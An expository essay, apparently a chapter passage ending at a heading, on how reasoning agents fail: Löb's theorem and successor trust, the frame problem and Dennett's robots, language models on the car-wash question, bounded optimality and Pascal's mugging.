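The agent does not cross. A sensible agent that saw a 1 per cent chance of crossing for a bad reason would calculate the expected utility of crossing as 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. This agent never does that calculation, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion had a utility of −0.000001.

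In another version, the agent reasons purely by proof, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. Demski finds the agent's refusal to cross understandable in that case, since it cannot prove its logic consistent, but he objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode.

He also claims that a logical inductor could cross safely many times, collect 10 each time, and then one day find the proof and stop. The post leaves out the argument for this claim, which is open to doubt. An agent that gave some weight to its record of safe crossings, instead of treating the proof as final, might keep crossing. But then trusting valid proofs more would make the agent's decisions worse, even though it should improve its beliefs. A theory of rational choice should explain why, and having the agent trust proofs less doesn't explain it.

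The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof about the ten-dollar note but allows the one about the bridge. Demski suggests that a full account of counterfactuals might solve both problems, or that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve, in which case any agent of this kind will have the weakness.

### Why an agent cannot prove its successor trustworthy

Löb's theorem also limits what an agent can prove about a better version of itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

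Suppose a program acts only when its axioms prove the action safe, and it wants to build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it is building the successor to think of things it has not. So it needs a general argument from two premises. The successor will do only what the axioms prove safe, and whatever the axioms prove safe is safe. The second premise has the form "if P is provable, then P is true", where P is any statement that a particular action is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this premise for every action could also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

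The original program can avoid this by adding an axiom stating that its old axioms prove only true statements. It can then trust a successor that uses the old axioms, but not one that also has the new axiom. The same limit applies to the successor, so, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the result, each agent's logic must be weaker than that of the agent before it, which makes the approach poorly suited to self-improvement.

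Trusting successors without proof is also dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant mention the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task every day because it trusts its future self to do it, and so never does it.

Some researchers have tried to weaken the assumptions that lead to Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form sentences about themselves, and offers two replacements. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses probability instead, starting from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer modifying itself.

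The conditions are strong. In their most realistic result, each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They regard logical induction as a starting point for something more realistic, but say it does not yet supply everything they need.

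### Which machines have this problem

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that nobody fully understands what it means for something inside the world to compare its options. They do not expect future AI systems to consist of formal logic, and they say they are not predicting that real machines will fail by working out their own actions. Demski likewise does not claim that situations like Troll Bridge are common.

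An agent that learns by trial and error, without reasoning about proofs, does not have this problem. If it tries taking the ten, it gets ten dollars and learns to choose the ten. *Troll Bridge* similarly argues that a trial-and-error learner that starts out expecting a good result will cross the bridge, and that a learner blown up every time it experiments is right to stop.

Language models do not choose by searching for proofs about their own code either. A proof of what a model will answer would have to trace an enormous calculation, and the model can answer without one. The problem could return if developers put a model inside a larger program that acted only on formally proved claims about what the whole system would do. That would be an unusual design, and the developers could add a chicken rule.

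People who study trained systems have taken more interest in the obstacle to self-trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that improve themselves, arguing that they cannot certify their own future reasoning. The paper replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and concludes that the formal limits restrict self-improvement without ruling it out. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses Löb's theorem to argue that generative models still cannot achieve unrestricted self-verification as they expand. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives related limits for systems that must verify a change to themselves before adopting it.

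These limits matter only to the extent that a system needs proof. When a company trains a new model, tests it and releases it if the results are good enough, it isn't trying to prove that everything the model concludes is true. The tests may miss something serious, but not because of Löb's theorem.

The 0/0 problem is more likely to affect trained systems, because it can arise in anything that predicts its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an idealised agent that infers it must be in a different universe from the real one when it considers an action to which its own policy gives zero probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) finds a similar gap in its own proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would answer questions about probabilities instead of pursuing goals. If a question assumes something inconsistent with the training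 data, the probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. The paper suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether revealing the answer might cause harm, which could block a dangerous answer but would not make it correct.

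## The robot and the bomb: calculation, judgement and limited time

The five-and-ten agent goes wrong only when it has plenty of time to look for proofs. Most real machines have too little time, because the world changes while they calculate. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this with a story about three robots.

R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along with the battery.

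Its designers conclude that a robot should deduce the side effects of its plans, and they build R1D1 to do so. Outside the same room, R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

The designers then build R2D1, which labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences, and that it must first find each one and put it on a list. The bomb goes off again while the robot is still adding to the list.

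R1D1 gets stuck because it has more true conclusions to draw than time to draw them. Everything it proves is true, and no paradox is involved. The story therefore gives better support than the liar paradox does to the popular belief that a logical machine would freeze.

### The frame problem

The difficulty was originally narrower. Early planning programs stored their knowledge as axioms and deduced what would be true after each action. In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed that such a program needs many axioms to state what stays the same. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and dials it. To prove that a conversation would follow, they had to add the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

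The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an even simpler case. An object is red and in the house. One axiom specifies an object's colour after it is painted, and another specifies its position after it is moved. If a robot paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, its program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because no axiom rules out a colour change when an object is moved. The designer has to add that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged and that painting it leaves its position unchanged. Statements like these are called frame axioms, and the need for so many of them is the frame problem.

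Suppose a household robot can perform 50 actions and keeps track of 200 facts, such as whether the kitchen door is open. The designer must specify how each action affects each fact, for a total of 50 × 200 = 10,000 combinations. If each action changes three facts, 150 statements describe changes and the other 9,850 describe facts that an action leaves unchanged. The designer cannot replace those 9,850 statements with general laws such as "anything blue stays blue", because that law fails if the robot can paint.

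Later logics reduced the count with a default rule called the common sense law of inertia, which says that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This rule replaces the 9,850 statements. Classical logic cannot express it, because there adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If new information shows that the robot moved the object into a pot of paint, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the object kept its colour. Logics that allow such withdrawals are called non-monotonic. Jon Doyle, who invented the truth maintenance system, helped to develop one of them.

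The default rule created a new problem. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. Everyone expects the man to die. But the default rule implies that the man stays alive, just as it implies that the gun stays loaded. It therefore allows two outcomes. Either the gun stays loaded and the man dies, or the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives. Each outcome requires one exception to the rule, and the early logics gave no reason to prefer the sensible one.

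Researchers eventually found several good solutions. Raymond Reiter's solution needs only classical logic and one statement for each fact. According to that statement, the fact is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false. The household robot would need 200 statements instead of 10,000, provided its designer has listed every action that can change each fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

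### Why relevance remained hard

A compact set of axioms does not tell a robot which consequences to work out. One early approach assumed that an action changes only what its description mentions. That was R1's mistake, since a description of pulling a wagon is unlikely to mention bombs. The designer can add that whatever is on a wagon moves with it, but there will always be another case. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard should also update the position of any spoon in the cup. It could find the spoon by checking every stored fact, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have far too many facts to check after every movement.

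It is hard to tell the robot what is relevant. Dennett quotes Minsky's observation that an axiom can only permit new conclusions and never forbids any. A program given axioms about relevance can still derive all the useless conclusions, and can now also derive that they are useless, as R2D1 does. A programmer can instead limit the search from outside the logic, but must then know in advance which kinds of consequence matter.

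That depends on the task. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write separate rules of relevance for each context, but to recognise which context it was in, the robot would need to know which features of the situation were relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

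The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the trouble went deeper, because almost anything a person knows could turn out to matter to almost any decision. His difficulty is how a machine would realise what to look up, which fast searching doesn't solve. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone has to type those two words first.

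McDermott answered that people often miss consequences too, so a machine with fallible rules of thumb would be no worse off. Dennett agrees that people make such mistakes, for example when they plan how to move a piano and then meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. Fodor replied that human fallibility does not explain how to draw the line between what to consider and what to ignore. He is right about that, though an engineer may not need a general explanation if the machine draws the line well enough.

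Knowing the probabilities does not solve the problem either. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions: the wagon's wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, no live elephants will be in the room with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. The robot still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before the bomb goes off.

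### Whether judgement is a kind of calculation

People usually notice the bomb without first thinking about the walls. Judgement here means this ability to see what matters in a situation without deriving it from explicit rules. Some critics of AI have argued that judgement is not calculation. If they are right, a faster R1D1 would still lack it.

Dreyfus based his argument on skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe how people learn to drive. An instructor gives the beginner rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. Experienced drivers respond to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and would drive worse if they went back to the rule. The brothers concluded that experts have stopped using rules, rather than learned to apply them faster. To test this, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at about five seconds a move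 while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, explains how Dreyfus applied this to the frame problem. Dreyfus thought the problem arose partly because AI researchers assumed that intelligent behaviour depends on representations, or stored descriptions of the world. A skilled driver who responds directly to the road has no list of stored facts to update. Some roboticists, led by Rodney Brooks, built machines that reacted to their sensors and stored little or nothing about the world. Dreyfus approved of the approach but thought these robots avoided the problem instead of solving it, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings.

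Turing had answered a similar argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", which people can follow consciously, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a person's body does whether or not the person knows them. Even if no list of rules of conduct covers everything a good driver does, there may be laws of behaviour that do, and a machine could calculate from those. Kaplan's games, even if one player is enough evidence, show only that he did not need much conscious analysis.

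Neural networks support Turing's reply, because nobody writes rules of conduct for them and yet every step of their computation is arithmetic. Dreyfus's argument is therefore much stronger against R1D1 than against a language model. He recognised that networks escaped some of his objections, but he doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it had something like a human body and human needs. Richard Loosemore draws a similar contrast between designs that reason by logic and designs in which many weak constraints jointly determine the answer.

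Dennett objects that the frame problem is everyone's problem, since brains must deal with it somehow. He suggests that explaining an expert's skill by saying she simply sees what matters is like explaining a magician's trick by saying he only appears to saw a woman in half. That is true, but it leaves out how the trick works. He thinks AI researchers deserve credit for discovering the problem, which philosophers had overlooked because they took the workings of common sense for granted.

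Joseph Weizenbaum's argument was moral. He had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, a computation that a programmer can write down, from choosing, an act of judgement that draws on values people acquire by living human lives. A program could decide, for example, whether a defendant's record passes a threshold for prison, but somebody has to choose how much weight to give to mercy. McCarthy once asked him what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question missed the point, because he believed computers ought not to do some kinds of work even if they can.

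He was right that calculation cannot supply its own goals, but this applies to people's calculations too, and a machine can get its values from its designers or its training data. Whether a machine should sentence criminals is a question about responsibility, and answering it would not show whether the machine would overlook the bomb on the wagon.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, draws a different distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He uses "reckoning" for the skilled manipulation of representations, which computers do very well. Judgement, for him, also requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about. A doctor with judgement cares whether a scan matches the patient, and takes responsibility if it does not. Smith argues that better reckoning will not turn into judgement by itself, but he does not rule out that someone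 could build a machine with judgement.

This is hard to test, because a machine that kept checking its representations against the world and correcting them would behave much as if it cared. But Smith's view suggests that a system that only reckons will sometimes give a fluent answer that makes no sense in the world. Researchers found many such answers in 2026.

### Language models at the car wash

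Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models a list of ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building close to collapse. Each model had to identify which facts mattered for a walk to the library, then revise the route after news of a closed path. Several of the commercial models scored highly, which is encouraging. But Oka devised the scoring scheme alone, and a list of ten facts, which R2D1 could have sorted in time, leaves out most of the frame problem.

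In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although he needed to take the car there to wash it. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), people discussing the post online soon connected it to the frame problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a follow-up in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

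Li and colleagues then examined how models arrive at "walk". They measured how strongly seven models, all with public internal numbers, leaned towards walking or driving as the distance to the car wash rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas a model that treated the car as necessary would favour driving at every distance. The need for the car only moved each model towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh answered correctly mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place.

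A correct answer can therefore mislead, because a model that always recommends driving gets the car wash question right but also recommends driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there. To distinguish such models from those that respond to the hidden requirement, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the requirement and reverses the sensible answer. They scored models by selectivity, which is how often a model takes the more demanding option when it is needed minus how often it takes that option when it is not.

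| | Takes the demanding option when needed | Takes it when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The best model did about as well as the people, though the researchers had used the same people's ratings to select the questions, which inflates the human score. All ten models tested erred more often by adding a requirement that didn't exist than by missing a real one. These results are respectable for machines with no frame axioms, but each question offered only two options and depended on a single fact.

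Models did much worse on harder questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that made it look like a calculation problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to do the task in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the 12 did so in less than 30%. The researchers kept only requests that a strong model had already failed, so these figures do not show how often models fail in everyday use. More capable models tended to do better, so the newest ones probably would too.

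Models sometimes recognised the trap and went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did so on 44% of the questions and refused on only 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues removed the surrounding task from a question that a model had handled this way, the model could often state the relevant common sense. Similarly, R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon but did not use that fact.

Wu and colleagues also report that a short instruction in the prompt greatly reduced the failures without retraining. Li and colleagues give a reason for caution about such remedies. One of their prompts raised GPT-5.4's score on questions with a hidden requirement by nine points but did not improve its selectivity, so the model had probably become more suspicious in general. Every question in Wu and colleagues' test contains a trap, so a model that suspected every request would do well on it.

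The rest of the prompt also affects the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 attempts when a short prompt made it reason in a set structure. With the same structure inside long prompts like those used in commercial products, it was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

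The models in these experiments were quick and fluent but missed a consequence that a child would see, which is how R1 failed. None of them got lost in deductions about the colour of the walls, so anyone who expects an AI to fail by reasoning too strictly would be looking for the wrong mistake.

### Russell's four definitions of rationality

R1D1 would have reached the right plan if the bomb had waited. Whether that makes it rational depends on the definition, and Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish four. (Stuart Russell is a computer scientist, not the Bertrand Russell who found the contradiction in Frege's logic.)

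A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. To state this precisely, they use an agent function f, which assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions, and a set of environments E that the agent might face. V(f, E) is the average utility that results from behaving as f specifies, weighted by how probable each environment is. The function of a perfectly rational agent is

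f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f

where "argmax" picks out whichever option gives the highest value. The formula does not mention a machine or the time it needs to think. Outside trivial environments, no real machine can behave this way, because the next thing happens before it has finished calculating.

A system has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns the decision that would have been right when it began to think. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that finds the best move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. R1D1 fits this definition, provided that its axioms are correct and it works through their consequences in an order that eventually reaches the bomb. It would then have found that it should take the battery off the wagon first, which would have been the right decision when it started. In Dennett's view, a creature that can solve any problem,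 given a million years, is not intelligent at all.

*Mind over Machine*, by the Dreyfus brothers, uses "calculative rationality" differently from Russell, to mean the step-by-step reasoning of beginners and merely competent performers, who break a situation into separate facts and apply rules to them. The book contrasts this with experts' intuition and with the "deliberative rationality" they use to reflect on that intuition. Speed is not part of the definition. A chess program that applies rules and moves within the time limit would be calculative in the Dreyfus sense, but its deliberation would not finish too late, which is the problem Russell's term is meant to capture.

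An agent with *metalevel rationality* allows for the time that thinking takes. For each decision, it chooses the best combination of calculations and action. With this approach, R1D1 would have skipped the walls and thought about the bomb. However, working out which calculations are worth performing is itself a calculation, often harder than the original problem. R2D1 used up its time this way, deciding what to ignore. Simple versions of metalevel rationality can still work well, such as a rule that limits how far a chess program looks ahead.

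*Bounded optimality* applies to programs instead of single decisions. If M is the machine, l is a program, and V(l, M, E) is the average utility that results from running l on M in those environments, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

V already accounts for the time a program takes on M, because a late action earns less. A machine with limited memory can run only a limited number of programs, so at least one of them must be the best or tied for best. Some program therefore always satisfies this definition, whereas a real machine may have no program that is perfectly rational.

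### How a deadline changes the best program

Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. It must choose a bin for each letter by the time the next one arrives. The program is a list of reading procedures that the machine runs in order. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is its chance of picking the right bin. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

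A small example from the paper has three procedures. The quick one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds with a quality of 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds with a quality of 0.7. The table gives the average score of four programs. A program scores 0 if no procedure finishes in time. In the last column, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

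| Program | Deadline at 3 seconds | At 6 seconds | At 8 seconds | Unknown, within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the machine knows the deadline, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. So the quick procedure is best with 3 seconds, the medium one with 6, and the slow one with 8.

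When the deadline is unknown, the most accurate procedure is no longer the best choice. This slow procedure finishes only if the deadline falls in the last 3 of the 10 seconds, so its average score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium one finishes half the time, for an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one gives an answer of quality 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 if it falls later, for an average of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

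Russell and Subramanian also simulated a letter sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds. They assumed a network's accuracy was 1 − e^(−0.9t) after t seconds, which is about 59% after one second and 99% after five. The program could also send a letter straight to a reject bin, which was at least as good as misreading it. The sorter did best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Using a network slow enough to be accurate but fast enough to finish 90% of the time worked badly when letters came quickly.

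The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so it would probably be different in a real sorting office. The reason for using a sequence is more general: a quick first reading gives the machine something to fall back on. This is why the sequence gained a bigger advantage over a single network when the gaps between letters varied more. R1D1 could have used the same approach, making a rough plan in a second or two and then improving it until it had to act.

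### When a shortcut is the best policy

The sorter's program may sort more letters correctly in a day than any other program the machine could run, and still send a letter to the wrong bin after a quick reading when the slow network would have read it correctly. Stopping early was irrational if judged by that letter alone.

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, goes further and argues that "rational action" has no clear meaning for a machine that cannot calculate the best action in time. He thinks the only sensible question is how to configure the machine so that it does best on average. That seems too strong, since it is clear which bin was the right one. But the engineer cannot conclude from one wrong bin that the machine's program is bad.

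For Dennett's robots, a useful shortcut would be to check what is on an object before moving it. This quick check would have revealed the bomb. It would miss a bomb tied to the wagon by a string, but in a world where such strings are rare, it might be the best check a robot has time for. A designer can work out this rule in advance, or a learning system can pick it up from many earlier wagons. Either way, most decisions about what is relevant are made before the bomb's timer starts.

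But the definition of bounded optimality gives no general method for finding the best program. Even a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold any of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify the best one. A program that is best in one set of environments may also do poorly in another. For example, the shortcut about wagons would be little use to a robot in a building where people hide bombs under the floor.

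The idea comes from the study of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that in 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with someone whose choices fit the information and computing power that people have. Such a person might take the first option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that simple shortcuts can do better than elaborate calculation in the right environment. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. An essay on the website Edge recommends bounded optimality as a fairer standard for people too, because deciding to pull a pedestrian out of a car's path is useless once the car has passed. Extra thinking can do harm even when there is time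 for it. A later section discusses errors in language models that grow with longer reasoning.

This defence of shortcuts can excuse too much. Russell himself remarks that researchers who make enough assumptions can show that people's apparent mistakes come from a program well suited to the limits of the human brain. That means little unless they have also looked for a better program that the same brain could run. "If it is close, walk" is a good shortcut for most destinations, so someone might defend the advice to walk to the car wash. The defence fails for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it gave the right answer every time with the short prompt, using only a little more text. Its advice to walk under the long prompts was therefore not the best it could do.

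## Two decision problems in which strict calculation gives an absurd or losing answer

Dennett's R1D1 failed because it ran out of time. Strict calculation can also fail when it is short and the arithmetic is right, as in two problems from philosophy and economics. In Pascal's mugging, a man calculates that he should give his wallet to a stranger who promises him magic. In the traveller's dilemma, two people who could have had $100 each end up with $2 each because of their reasoning.

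### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the value, Pascal replies that a payment that large is far less likely.

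The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have the power to grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal values every happy day equally, however many he already has. He puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will use them to keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸, which gives an expected value of

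10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

Paying costs one day, so Pascal expects to gain 99, and he hands over the wallet.

More scepticism would not have saved Pascal, because he stated his odds before the mugger named the reward. If he had put the odds at 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days. Anyone who reasons this way will give their wallet to any stranger who promises enough.

The name comes from an earlier post by Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, in which the stranger makes a threat instead. He says that unless he is given five dollars, he will use magic powers to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. A person would laugh at the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI that strictly multiplied probabilities by utilities would lack that instinct, and that the tiny chance of so many deaths could outweigh everything else in its calculation. He wrote that he had no satisfactory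 answer.

### Doubting larger promises more

Pascal could have become more doubtful as the promise grew. Suppose he thinks the chance of receiving N happy days is never more than 1 in 10N. The expected value of the promise is then at most a tenth of a happy day, whatever N is, so he keeps his wallet.

Pascal himself uses this reply when the mugger offers money, and Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger does not object. But when the mugger starts talking about magic, Pascal drops the reply and accepts the same probability for any promise, however generous. He loses his wallet because of this concession, which expected utility theory does not require him to make.

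It is harder to explain why the probability should always fall fast enough. One standard way to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence is to favour simple hypotheses. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of this idea, halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. But short programs can describe gigantic numbers, as Yudkowsky points out. In a notation that uses arrows for repeated powers, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers containing that many threes. A program needs only a few more digits to add another arrow, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger one.

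The economist Robin Hanson gave another reason for doubt, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. If one person's choice decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should start by assuming a probability of about 1 in N that they really are. The probability therefore falls as fast as the stakes rise. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could apply even to claims that are probable enough to act on. If the mugger rearranged the stars to spell Pascal's name, for example, a penalty of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ would still keep Pascal from believing him, because hallucination would always be more likely. This is a real drawback, though few people will ever face such a case.

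The possibility that the stranger will kill his victims if he *does* get the money cancels out his threat only if the two outcomes are exactly equally probable. With stakes this large, even a minute difference in probability would decide what the agent did.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Jeffrey Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and the two discuss how far this would help him plan for future muggings. The advice is sensible because nobody has the experience to tell odds of 10⁻¹⁶ from odds of 10⁻²⁰, and that difference decides whether Pascal should pay.

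### The devil's offers

Doubting the mugger does not solve the problem, because it also arises when the odds are known. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999² (about 0.998), and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

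Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*: for any certain good and any tiny probability, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. It may be *timid*: at some point, a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Or it may be *non-transitive*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They mostly set non-transitive theories aside. Others may be able to exploit an agent with such preferences through a series of trades, which a later section discusses.

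Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show that timidity is harder to defend than it seems when one imagines turning down the devil at the 40,000th swap, when the prize is already absurd. Suppose there is a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and that a timid theory says this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Now suppose the raffle instead saves 10,000 lives with probability 9.9% and 999 lives with probability 0.1%. This is surely an improvement, since when the raffle saves anyone, it almost always saves ten times as many people, and at worst it saves one fewer. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one life from the smaller, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves no one. If every step was an improvement, this raffle is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong.

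### Limiting how much an outcome can be worth

The usual timid reply to the mugger is to put an upper limit on utility. If no number of happy days can be worth more than a million times as much as one, then at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ the mugger's promise is worth at most a ten-billionth of one happy day.

Only a firm limit on Pascal's utility stops the mugger. It is not enough for each extra happy day to add less utility than the one before. If Pascal's utility were the square root of the number of happy days, in the style of Bernoulli's lottery, the mugger would just have to promise more than 10³² days.

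The limit has strange effects in less exotic cases. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a limit that 10 billion years of happy life nearly reaches, and offer a choice between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

An agent close enough to its limit will choose A, giving up a 50% chance of a vastly longer life to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

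The effects are worse if the limit applies to the value of the whole world. If enough happy people had lived in distant galaxies long ago, the world's value would already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty today would add almost nothing to it. But Pascal cares only about his own happy days, so this objection doesn't apply to him. He could accept a limit and the odd choice between the two bets that comes with it.

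### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another timid reply is to treat any sufficiently small probability as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, suggested this in a 1714 letter, and people do something similar whenever they cross a road without considering the chance of being hit by a meteorite.

Ignoring every extremely improbable outcome fails as a strict rule. An even chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different ways those years could go, each extremely improbable, so Pascal would have to ignore them all. An airline that ignored a one-in-a-million fault on each flight could expect ten accidents in ten million flights.

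Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end, except to break ties. It avoids the problem with the ten happy years, but its results depend on the exact threshold. Suppose one gamble offers a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives, and that chance is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold. Another offers a chance of creating one good life, and that chance is the same distance above it. Under this rule, the first gamble is no better than the second. The rule can also still favour long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no limit, Pascal should give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of something large enough.

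### Accepting the gamble

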